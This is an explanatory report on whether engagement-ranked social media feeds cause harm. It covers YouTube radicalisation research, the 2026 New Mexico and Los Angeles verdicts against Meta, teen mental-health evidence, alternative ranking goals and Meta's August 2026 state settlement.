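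Browsing data gives less support to the claim. In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021) followed more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. They found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused people to watch far-right videos. People who watched these videos also tended to visit similar content on other sites, which suggests that they were already interested in such content. However, browsing records don't show which recommendations people ignored.

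In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recorded what YouTube recommended to 1,181 Americans in 2020 and what they watched. Only 6 per cent watched any video from an extremist channel. Most of this viewing came from a small group who had already expressed high racial and gender resentment. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended extremist channels to people who didn't subscribe to them.

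### Audits with automated accounts

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 automated accounts, which let the researchers control what each "viewer" watched. As the accounts followed a trail of suggested videos, they got more recommendations from conspiracy, alt-right and similar channels, especially if they had started with very right-wing videos. Such channels never supplied more than 2.5 per cent of recommendations, but 36 per cent of the accounts got at least one recommendation from them. Which figure matters more depends on how much harm a single recommendation can do.

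An automated account that always accepts recommendations doesn't behave like a person. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) addressed this by giving several accounts the same real person's viewing history. One account then kept watching what the person had actually watched, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the person had chosen, and the difference was largest for people who watched a lot of partisan content.

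### Why YouTube's 2019 changes matter

YouTube changed its recommendations between these studies, so they can't be combined to show that the early warnings were wrong. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, meaning videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. It trained the models that identified these videos on human evaluators' judgements, much as search engines use relevance grades. In June it banned videos claiming that one group is superior to others in order to justify discrimination. By December it reported that Americans were spending 70 per cent less time on borderline videos recommended to them from channels they didn't subscribe to.

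A 2020 study therefore tested a different algorithm on a different collection of videos than YouTube had in 2016. If, for example, recommendations led to 10 hours of borderline viewing per thousand users before the changes and 3 hours afterwards, the average of 6.5 hours would describe neither system. The later audits can't refute Tufekci's account of 2016, although that account isn't evidence of what YouTube recommends now.

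YouTube's 70 per cent figure also suggests that the earlier system supplied a substantial part of the borderline viewing. However, the company gave no absolute numbers, and the category includes fake medical cures as well as politics. The browsing study from 2016 to 2019 is the best evidence against the early claim because most of its data predates the changes, but researchers can no longer audit the old algorithm directly.

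### Altering the recommendations

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether recommendations change people's opinions in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a video site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. The site used real YouTube videos and recommendations, which they altered to give some people a balanced choice and others a slanted one. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on attitudes to subjects such as gun control and the minimum wage.

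This counts against the idea that slanted recommendations quickly change most people's politics. It is weaker evidence about extremism, which is rare and may take months to develop. If YouTube radicalised one viewer in 10,000, that would be 10,000 people out of 100 million, but an experiment with 9,000 participants would include only about one of them, too few to noticeably affect the average. Finding such people would require years of viewing records for a very large group and a way to know what they would have watched without recommendations.

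### Contribution or sole cause?

Ranking contributed to a harm if a different ranking would have led to less of it. Ranking can meet that standard even when other causes mattered far more. Myanmar's military planned and carried out its campaign, and its propaganda would have been dangerous even without an algorithm, but an algorithm that showed the propaganda to more people would still have contributed to the harm.

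By that standard, the case is strongest for Facebook's effect on what people saw and what parties posted, because the company's staff could change the ranking weights and measure the result. There is good evidence that hate speech on Facebook contributed to the violence in Myanmar, but it is uncertain how much of that was due to ranking. The case against YouTube is weakest for the system it has used since 2019, and its earlier system is harder to judge.

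Facebook preserved data from the Myanmar accounts and pages it removed in 2018, and in 2020 it began giving some of it to the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar. If the company also kept records of how each viewer came to see a post, investigators could work out how much of the audience came through recommendations and how much already followed the military's pages.

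## What has been established about harm to young users?

In August 2026 a New Mexico judge ruled that Facebook and Instagram had substantially contributed to a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers. There is good evidence that platforms have recommended harmful posts and dangerous contacts to young people, and that Meta designed its apps to hold teenagers' attention. Researchers still dispute whether social media has made teenagers as a group more depressed or anxious, and experiments have found only small average effects.

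Arguments about young users often merge the claims that apps show them harmful content, prolong their use, and worsen their average mental health, although each can be true without the others. An app might show a self-harm video to a girl who puts her phone down a minute later, or keep a boy awake until two in the morning with harmless football clips. Even if both happened often, teenagers' average mental health might hardly change, because most users could be unaffected and some might benefit.

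### The New Mexico case

The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, and the court tried the case in two phases. In the first, a jury decided whether Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misrepresenting or leaving out the risks of its platforms. In March 2026 the jurors found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

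That number is the jury's count of people under 18 who had used the platform because nobody had properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes the jury instruction. The number is not a count of injured teenagers, and the penalty punishes Meta for what it failed to tell young users.

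In the second phase, Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid considered without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public. Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may order a factory to clean up its emissions but not to close. Biedscheid accepted the comparison, treating psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children as the pollution, and found that it had spread to schools, hospitals and law enforcement.

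Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund, meant to repair the harm, on top of the jury's penalty. The fund includes $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year programme, but Biedscheid allowed only five years because a longer one would have paid for harm that does not exist yet. He also reduced the sum because other companies share responsibility.

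### Engagement features and problematic use

Much of the evidence on design comes from Meta's own documents. In an internal presentation from May 2020, arrows led from fewer notifications to fewer sessions, and from fewer sessions to less time spent. The presentation also described teenagers as attracted to emotion, novelty and reward, and therefore "very vulnerable". Several witnesses discussed a report showing that Meta knew as early as 2018 that autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications were "addictive-like".

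One of these documents, a research presentation from June 2023, described ranking for teenagers as "especially driven by engagement terms". The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan testified that Meta could instead ask users more often what they value, and could measure value over the long run. He had found that the company commonly ran very short experiments. Biedscheid concluded that Meta had designed features to optimise engagement and that these features were harmful to teenagers.

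In August 2022 a Meta presentation called "Late Night Use" reported that, among teenagers who used Instagram during one week, 18.3 per cent showed behaviours associated with problematic use and 7.4 per cent used the app at hours that probably cut into their sleep. The 1 per cent of New Mexico teenagers who spent the most time on Facebook used it for at least 290 minutes a day.

These figures show that many teenagers used Instagram in worrying ways and that Meta knew it. But behaviour associated with a problem isn't enough to diagnose addiction, and the percentages can't show how the same teenagers would have behaved with a less engaging app. The 2020 election experiments provide better evidence that design affects how much time people spend on an app. People given a chronological feed spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram, although these participants were adults.

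### Recommending teenagers to groomers

Instagram recommends people as well as posts. In June 2019 Meta examined what Instagram was recommending to "groomers", adults who befriend children to abuse them, and reported that 26 per cent of the people Instagram recommended to them were teenagers.

Whether 26 per cent is high depends on what share of users are teenagers. In New Mexico in March 2024, Instagram had 195,453 monthly users aged 13 to 17 and 1,030,640 adult users, so teenagers made up about 16 per cent. The comparison is rough because the 26 per cent figure comes from a different year and place, but it suggests that Instagram recommended teenagers to groomers more often than random selection would have.

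A recommender can do this without anyone intending it. Meta's tests in the same month found that users who followed minors' accounts were recommended similar accounts, which is how recommendation normally works. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the product is very good at matching people to their interests, and that it works just as well when the interest is "little girls". In an internal chat in October 2020, an employee attributed 80 per cent of the adult–minor connections that broke Meta's rules to People You May Know, a feature that suggests new contacts.

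This is the clearest evidence in the case that a ranking system delivered something dangerous, because the company measured the recommendations directly. But the figures are several years old, and Biedscheid acknowledged that Meta had significantly improved its protections for teenagers during the lawsuit.

### What the court ordered and refused

The orders cover Facebook and Instagram accounts in New Mexico, and these are the main decisions about users under 18:

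| Subject | Decision |
|---|---|
| Push notifications | None from 10 pm to 7 am or during school hours, except messages from connected users and urgent alerts |
| "Like" counts | Hidden unless a parent or guardian agrees to show them |
| Time | At most 90 hours a month across both platforms |
| Contact with adults | No recommending minors' accounts to unconnected adults, and no messages from such adults |
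| Meta's chatbots | No romantic or sexualised conversations |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | No change |
| Design of the algorithms | No change |
| Independent child safety monitor | Refused |

Biedscheid granted no relief on "the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms" (paragraph 173 of the judgment). He found the state's requests vague and aspirational, and thought they would interfere unreasonably with Meta's business. He also thought they would likely violate the First Amendment's protection of speech and Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what others post, because they would change how the platforms display content. Section 230 had not protected Meta from the nuisance claim itself, because that claim concerned design.

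The ban on recommending minors' accounts to adults restricts what a recommender can show, but Meta could comply by filtering out those accounts at the end, much as feeds apply other policy rules, without changing the weights in its value model. Biedscheid had heard that engagement terms drive teenagers' ranking, and he found that algorithmic recommendations help to cause problematic use, but his order leaves those terms in place.

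The judge did not restrict autoplay or infinite scroll, for similar legal reasons and because the whole industry uses them. He thought restricting only Meta could damage it unfairly, so he considered this a matter for lawmakers. Torrez had wanted the court to force Meta to remove such features, according to Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*.

The 90-hour time limit averages three hours a day, so it would affect only heavy users. Someone who spends 290 minutes a day on Facebook would reach it after about 19 days. A teenager who regrets spending two hours a day on Instagram would never reach it.

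### Meta's defence

Meta argued that many things affect teenagers' mental health and that other apps are more popular. In a 2024 survey of American teenagers, 73 per cent used YouTube daily and 57 per cent used TikTok, compared with 50 per cent for Instagram and 20 per cent for Facebook. Three of Meta's expert witnesses testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health harms.

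Biedscheid agreed that teenagers in New Mexico face other difficulties, including poverty and violence, but held that this didn't excuse Meta from dealing with its own contribution. On the popularity of other apps, he replied that the kind of use mattered more than the amount, and cited school staff who said Instagram caused them the most trouble. He rejected the scientific experts' approach as too restrictive because it left out relevant evidence, such as what doctors had seen in their patients.

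Meta said it would appeal. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) quotes the company as "confident in our record of protecting teens online" and notes that Meta has no deadline for introducing the changes. Under the judgment, the five-year period also pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Later in August, Meta agreed to pay 47 states up to $17.1 billion over similar claims, according to *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (News From The States, 2026).

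Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics told Huamani and Schuettler that it is unclear which features do the most harm. She expects the evidence for each feature to look weaker when researchers test it alone, because the features work in combination. If she is right, hiding "like" counts and silencing notifications could achieve little while the feed stays the same.

### The Los Angeles verdict

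The Los Angeles case concerned one person, a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as KGM or Kaley. She said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had made her mental health struggles worse. On 25 March 2026, a day after the New Mexico jury's verdict, the jurors found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in causing her harm. They awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million to punish the companies.

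Her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay because Section 230 would have protected the companies from a claim about other people's posts. Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app" (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). One of YouTube's main arguments was that it is not a social media platform (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026), though that label makes little difference to whether autoplay keeps a child watching.

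In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or grant a new trial. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July.

Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and the courts are trying a few first as test cases. The second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection. Meta had settled, leaving Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only defendant (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). On 2 November, Snap settled with the two teenagers who were suing it (Reuters, 2026, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*). In July, a Florida teenager had dropped his case against Meta days before trial, after the other companies settled with him (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*).

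### What a verdict proves

A civil verdict means that the jury or judge found a claim more likely than not on the evidence. The Los Angeles jury found that two companies were negligent and that their negligence harmed Kaley. It wasn't asked how social media affects the average teenager, and its verdict would be a poor guide to that because people who sue are not a random sample.

A small average effect doesn't refute the verdict either. Suppose an app makes 2 in 100 teenagers much more depressed, by a full standard deviation on a depression scale, and doesn't affect the other 98. The average effect would be 0.02 standard deviations, which most studies would miss, but Kaley could still be one of the teenagers harmed.

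The New Mexico judgment goes further because Biedscheid made a finding about a whole population. But the legal question was whether Meta's platforms were a significant cause, alongside others. A judge can answer that by deciding which experts are more convincing, while researchers would want other teams to repeat the result. An appeal might not settle the science, since appeal courts mostly review legal errors and could reverse either decision over Section 230 without disagreeing with any of the mental health evidence. Settlements and withdrawn cases prove even less, because companies and claimants both have reasons to avoid a trial.

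### Self-harm posts in young people's feeds

The best-known case of harmful recommendations is that of Molly Russell, who died in London in November 2017, aged 14. At her inquest in September 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". An inquest establishes how somebody died and does not decide who is legally liable.

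According to records at the inquest, she had saved, liked or shared 16,300 posts on Instagram in her last six months. About 2,100 of them, or 13 per cent, concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. Walker found that algorithms had led to binges of images, videos and text, some of which she had not asked for. He judged that this material had probably contributed to her death in a more than minimal way. Pinterest, which had sent her emails suggesting posts about depression, admitted that its site had not been safe. Meta's witness maintained that it was generally safe to let people express such feelings.

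The records are strong evidence of what one teenager saw, but they are less clear about how much the posts worsened her depression, which may also have led her to look for them. The coroner's standard of "more than minimal" covers a wide range of possible effects.

Researchers have used test accounts to see whether TikTok would recommend similar material to other users. For *Deadly by Design* (2022), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened eight accounts in four countries, all with a stated age of 13. For half an hour, its researchers paused on and liked any video about body image or mental health. One account got a video about suicide within 2.6 minutes. Accounts with "loseweight" in their usernames got 12 times as many videos about self-harm and suicide as the others.

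TikTok objected that real people don't use the app this way. The researchers also counted every video on these subjects, including those that might help someone recover, so their totals overstate the amount of harmful material.

Amnesty International ran longer tests for *Driven into Darkness* (2023). Its partners programmed more than 30 automated accounts to behave like 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States, and had some of them rewatch videos about mental health. After five or six hours, nearly half of the videos shown to those accounts were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times the share for accounts not programmed to show an interest in the subject. In a separate manual test, some videos romanticised or encouraged suicide.

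These tests show that TikTok's recommendations could quickly concentrate on a distressing subject once an account showed interest in it. One would expect this from engagement ranking, because rewatching a video looks the same whether the viewer is fascinated or in distress. The tests can't show how many real teenagers have such feeds, because the researchers decided in advance what the accounts would watch.

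### What the New Mexico figures assume

In the New Mexico case, the largest population-wide estimates of harm came from Zachary Ward, a health science expert who analysed a 2023 state survey of students and the medical literature. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court accepted his conclusion that 1 in 10 children aged 11 to 17 in the state had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. He attributed 26 per cent of cases of depressive symptoms to social media, and 40 per cent of disordered eating among middle-school pupils.

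The judgment calls such a percentage an attributable fraction. The standard formula is

attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

where p is the share of people exposed and RR, the risk ratio, is how many times as likely they are to have the problem. In New Mexico, students who used social media more than once an hour were 36 per cent more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less, which makes RR 1.36. If half of all students used it that often, the formula would attribute 15 per cent of cases to frequent use.

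The formula gives the right answer only if social media causes the whole difference between the groups. Depressed teenagers may turn to their phones more, and a troubled home could lead to both depression and heavy use. If those explanations accounted for most of the difference and the true risk ratio was 1.1, the answer would fall to just under 5 per cent. Ward adjusted for other influences recorded in the survey, but unrecorded ones could still explain part of the difference.

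### Correlations and deactivation experiments

Other surveys find weaker links. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, 2019) analysed data on more than 350,000 teenagers. It ran the analysis in thousands of reasonable ways, to avoid picking the one with the most striking result, and found that technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in wellbeing.

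Jean Twenge, who later testified for New Mexico, and Jonathan Haidt, author of *The Anxious Generation*, replied that this average mixes social media with television, and girls with boys. For girls and social media alone, they and their colleagues found correlations of up to roughly 0.2, which would explain about 4 per cent of the variation, ten times the earlier figure. These correlations do not establish that social media causes harm.

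Experiments deal with reverse causation by assigning people at random to give up an app. Hunt Allcott and colleagues have run the largest. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), they paid American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. In a second study, published in 2025, more than 35,000 people gave up either Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election, for six weeks in one group and one week in the other. The table also includes a study of what happened when Facebook first reached American colleges:

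| Study | Comparison | Change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues (2020) | Facebook off for four weeks | Wellbeing better by 0.09 |
| Allcott and colleagues (2025) | Facebook off for six weeks instead of one | Emotional state better by 0.06 |
| Allcott and colleagues (2025) | Instagram off for six weeks instead of one | Emotional state better by 0.04 |
| Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) | Facebook's arrival at a college | Mental health worse by 0.085 |

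An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. The participants also knew which group they were in, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. In 2024, Christopher Ferguson reviewed 27 experiments and estimated the average benefit of using less social media at 0.088 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had included breaks of only a few days, when people may mostly miss their apps. They said that experiments of two weeks or more tend to find benefits.

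A small average effect can still mean many extra cases. Suppose 10 per cent of teenagers would have symptoms of depression without social media, and symptom scores follow a bell curve. If social media worsened everyone's score by 0.06 standard deviations, the share would rise to 11.1 per cent, and social media would account for about a tenth of all cases. For Ward's 26 per cent to be right, the effect would have to be about 0.18, three times as large. The experiments don't rule out an effect that large, because people who gave up one app could spend the time on another, and almost all participants were adults. In the 2025 study, the benefit of leaving Instagram was concentrated among women under 25.

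### The National Academies and the critics

In December 2023, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine released *Social Media and Adolescent Health*, a review of the research. Their committee concluded that the literature did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescents' health at the population level. It recognised that some young people are harmed and others helped, and called for better research and more access to platforms' data.

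Biedscheid cited this review for the benefits of social media, for how many teenagers use each app, and for other proposed explanations of the decline in mental health, such as gun violence and poverty. He did not discuss its main conclusion, which contradicts his own. Newer evidence could justify a different conclusion, and Ward's analysis was specific to New Mexico. But it relied on a survey that recorded students' social media use and their symptoms at the same time, and the committee had found that kind of evidence insufficient.

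The psychologist Candice Odgers made a similar argument in *Nature* in 2024, before either verdict. She wrote that the science did not support the idea that digital technology was causing an epidemic of mental illness, and argued that young people who already have mental health problems use social media differently and more often. If she is right, the finding about New Mexico's teenagers as a whole goes further than the evidence. Her argument doesn't undermine the findings about groomers, which rest on Meta's own records of what it recommended.

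Haidt's best reply is that experiments on individuals miss effects on whole groups. A girl who quits Instagram on her own may lose touch with her friends, but if they all quit, they might see more of each other. The study of colleges by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin comes closest to testing this, because Facebook opened to whole colleges at different times. It found that students' mental health got worse, but by no more than the effect of deactivation in the 2020 experiment would suggest.

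The study by Braghieri and colleagues also provides little evidence about ranking. Facebook spread through the colleges in the study before it introduced its News Feed in September 2006, when it also had no infinite scroll or autoplay. Braghieri and colleagues think the most likely cause of the harm is that students compared themselves unfavourably with their peers. People can make such comparisons by looking through friends' photos in any order.

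## What can replace engagement as the goal?

Platforms could rank posts by predicted survey answers, quality, effect on whether users stay for years, approval across political divides, or values that users choose. Tests show that each can improve some part of a feed, often with little loss of usage. But regulators have mostly let companies choose the ranking goal. They have focused on giving people a feed without personalisation and limiting when and how long teenagers can use the apps.

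### Predicting survey answers

YouTube and Meta already use predicted survey answers in their rankings, but how much this changes a feed depends on the weight the predictions get. Take a video site that ranks by

score = expected minutes + s × P(4 or 5 stars)

where s is the weight of the survey prediction. These are the scores of three videos with different values of s:

| Video | Expected minutes | Chance of 4 or 5 stars | Score, s = 0 | Score, s = 5 | Score, s = 20 |
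|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity feud | 14 | 30% | 14 | 15.5 | 20 |
| Football highlights | 10 | 60% | 10 | 13 | 22 |
| Cooking lesson | 8 | 80% | 8 | 12 | 24 |

The lesson overtakes the feud only when the survey weight s is above 12, so a weight of 20 reverses the order, while a weight of 5 leaves it the same as without the survey. A company can therefore truthfully say that it ranks by satisfaction while changing very little, if it gives the survey a small weight.

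Survey models have other weaknesses. Someone annoyed enough to close the app won't answer the question, so the training data may come mostly from contented users. If the model predicts satisfaction mainly from past clicks and viewing, it may also favour much the same posts as before. Ranking by people's answers can have unwelcome effects too. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences was less angry, but largely because it left out the other political side.

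The broadest review of such methods is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, which grew out of a workshop with experts from companies and universities. It found strong evidence that ranking by engagement keeps users coming back, and that adding surveys about individual posts, or signals of their quality, can retain even more of them. But changes to ranking rarely affected overall satisfaction or wellbeing enough for an ordinary experiment to detect. Companies choose which of their tests to publish, so the public evidence may understate the drawbacks of using these signals.

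### Rating the quality of a post

A quality signal describes the post or its source rather than the user's reaction, much like a search rater's grade. One way to get such a signal is to ask the public which news sources they trust. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tried this in 2019 with 60 American news sites. When they gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

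The ratings worked partly because people distrusted sites they had never heard of. That distrust helps against made-up news sites, but a feed that used the ratings would also rank a good local newspaper lower if few people knew it. A platform could pay experts to rate sources instead, though it would then have to defend its choice of experts.

Demoting low-quality content can raise or lower usage, depending on what the platform removes and what it shows instead. Cristos Goodrow of YouTube wrote in 2021 that watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months when the company demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos. Mark Zuckerberg, however, said in January 2018 that changes at Facebook such as showing fewer viral videos had cut time on the site by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users.

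### Aiming for long-run retention

A company that wants people to stay for years has a reason not to annoy them today. It could judge each ranking by how many users are still active a year later, but few companies want to wait that long. They can look for early signs that predict how many users will stay.

*Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), by Henning Hohnhold and colleagues at Google, reports that people who see poor search ads gradually learn to ignore ads altogether, which a short experiment misses. Google used the results to justify halving the number of ads on its mobile search pages. Meta's analysts described a similar pattern in 2022, after Facebook sent some users far fewer notifications. Those users visited less at first, and Facebook would have rejected the change after a two-week test, but in the long run they used the app more.

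Both examples concern ads and notifications, not the order of a feed, where the effects on retention may be much smaller. The usual rule of thumb for the number of users needed in each group of an experiment is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share who return and d is the change to detect. If 70 per cent return, reliably detecting a rise of 0.1 percentage points takes about 3.4 million users in each group. The largest platforms can do this, but smaller ones can't.

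Retention is still a form of engagement. Optimising for it discourages feeds that drive people away but, as the two-selves model shows, not feeds that waste most of their users' time.

### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on different sides approve of. The best-known working example is Community Notes, the system X uses to decide which user-written corrections to display under posts. It uses matrix factorisation, with nearly the same equation that Netflix Prize teams used for films:

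predicted approval = μ + b_u + b_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, b_u is how generous the rater is, and f_u × f_n is how well the note suits the rater's viewpoint. The remaining term, b_n, is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint. Netflix would have used the whole prediction to choose films for one person, while X uses b_n to choose notes for everyone.

Suppose 80 per cent of a site's users are on the left and 20 per cent are on the right:

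| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Approval among all users | Appeal regardless of viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a right-wing politician | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| Report on flood repairs | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Ranking by total approval puts the attack first, because the left outnumbers the right. The last column estimates what somebody halfway between the two sides would think of each item, and ranking by that estimate puts the flood report first.

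Cunningham and colleagues found evidence that approval from varied users is a good sign of quality. There is less evidence that bridging changes attitudes. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, replacing political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties had no significant effect on polarisation by itself.

The method's results also depend on which divide it bridges. A post attacking a small minority could win approval from both main parties, and an algorithm that bridged only party divisions would promote it. An unpopular but correct warning would rank low because the method rewards approval across groups. Bridging is safer for choosing among posts about a dispute than for deciding who is right.

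### Ranking by the user's own values

Language models make it possible to rank posts by values such as tolerance or tradition, which no button measures. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tested this with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values. GPT-4o rated how strongly each post on X expressed each value, from 0 to 6. Every user had a weight between −1 and 1 for each value, and the score was

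score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where v is the post's rating for a value and w is the user's weight. For someone with a weight of 1 for caring and −0.5 for power, a post about a volunteer that rates 5 for caring and 0 for power scores 5. A boast that rates 1 for caring and 3 for power scores −0.5.

The team checked GPT-4o's ratings on 4,562 posts that at least four people had also rated. The model's ratings differed from the people's average by 0.95 points, while a typical human rater's differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07.

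In the first experiment, 141 Americans filled in a questionnaire about their values. A browser extension collected about 270 posts at a time from their own X feeds, and the researchers ranked them by one of the person's top four values. Participants saw the first 20 posts from this ranking next to the first 20 in X's order, without labels, and picked the feed with more of that value. They were right 76.1 per cent of the time. Nearly 37 per cent got all four comparisons right, compared with about 6 per cent expected from guessing. Participants recognised caring 89.7 per cent of the time but did no better than chance on respect, defined as avoiding upsetting others.

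In the second experiment, 250 people used sliders to set the weights themselves. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for those who changed more than one. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so people who combined several values could only just see the difference their choices made.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also compared the two orders for 47 people who could move all 19 sliders. The average rank correlation was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The sliders made a big difference, but this doesn't show that X's order was a bad match for what people wanted, because a random shuffle would also have a correlation of about 0 with X's order. Their conclusion that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see therefore goes too far.

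In X's own ranking, pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values, and personal values were much stronger than social ones. The team takes this as support for the view that engagement ranking favours individualistic content. But there was no chronological feed for comparison, so the pattern may only reflect what people post.

The rating scale also has a practical flaw. A post gets 0 for tolerance both when it has nothing to do with tolerance and when it is openly intolerant. Somebody who turns tolerance up will therefore see more posts that express tolerance, but hateful posts will rank no lower than unrelated ones.

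The study tested whether people could recognise the new feeds, not whether they preferred them, felt better or would keep using them. Each person took part in one session and saw only posts that X had already ranked for engagement. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues expect platforms to use values alongside engagement and to launch only changes that keep engagement acceptable. They also warn that people might shut out opposing values, and suggest limiting how far anyone can turn a value up or down.

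### What Meta agreed to in August 2026

Meta settled with most American states on 26 August 2026, eight days after a federal trial began in Oakland, California. The states had accused the company of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use and of misleading the public about the risks, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026).

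The main restrictions apply by default to users under 18, and some would tighten if Meta's rivals accepted similar terms. Meta (2026) describes them as follows:

| Subject | Now | If rivals join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | One hour per app |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
| How long Meta must keep both | Five years | Ten years |

Only a parent can lift the daily limit or the night block, and neither covers direct messages. The stricter daily limit may be looser than it sounds, since it allows one hour per app, and a teenager who uses both apps can still spend two hours a day on them.

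Teenagers will also get a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and further prompts when they reach 60 and 90 minutes in a day. Meta will hide like counts by default and mute most notifications during school hours. Teenagers can turn off autoplay or choose a non-personalised feed as their default. Meta must periodically remind them that they can choose this feed, and parents can make it compulsory. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that Meta must answer 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

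An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years and can take concerns to the attorneys general. Meta will also share data from users who consent with a new research foundation.

### Is it $12 billion, $17 billion or $18 billion?

The totals differ because they count different states and different conditions. Meta puts the total at $18 billion, with $12.7 billion guaranteed and $5.3 billion that depends on its rivals. *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the District of Columbia's attorney general gave a total of $17.1 billion, with $12.1 billion guaranteed and $5 billion conditional. Most of the gap is Texas, which made its own deal for just over $1 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) adds the two deals together to reach about $18 billion. Texas is on Meta's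 list of 52 attorneys general but not on California's list of 51.

Accounts also differ on which rivals' participation affects how much Meta owes. Meta names YouTube and TikTok. Each would have to adopt a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks, and pay an amount matching Meta's conditional share. Tech Policy Press, citing the settlement, also includes Snap. If none joins, Meta owes only the guaranteed part, about $1.3 billion a year for ten years.

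### The ranking objective stays the same

Neither Meta's summary of the settlement nor California's contains a term that sets, limits or discloses the weights in Meta's ranking. Like the New Mexico order, the settlement lets Meta rank teenagers' feeds by predicted engagement.

The non-personalised feed comes closest, because it removes the predictions for those who choose it. The daily limit also weakens the incentive slightly, because once a teenager has used up the two hours, a more gripping feed can't gain Meta any more of their time that day. But if a teenager spends 40 minutes a day on the apps, Meta can still gain up to 80 more.

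The 15-minute prompts could be useful evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues suggested using such reminders to test whether a feed keeps people longer than they want. If Meta gave the research foundation the share of teenagers who leave after each prompt, researchers could compare that share under different rankings.

Critics disagree about how much the terms add. EPIC, a privacy group, calls them an improvement but points out that most repeat what state laws already require or what Meta says it already offers teenagers. In *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Greene (2026) argues that the deal is bad for all users. Florida refused to join because it thought the terms were too weak, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

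### European rules

Besides requiring an explanation and a feed without profiling, the European Union's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks their services pose, including risks to children and to people's wellbeing. The law lists changes to recommender systems as one way to reduce these risks, but doesn't specify what a recommender should maximise.

A right to choose another feed is of little use if the app keeps switching back. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the non-profiled option easy to find and to preserve the user's choice, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom.

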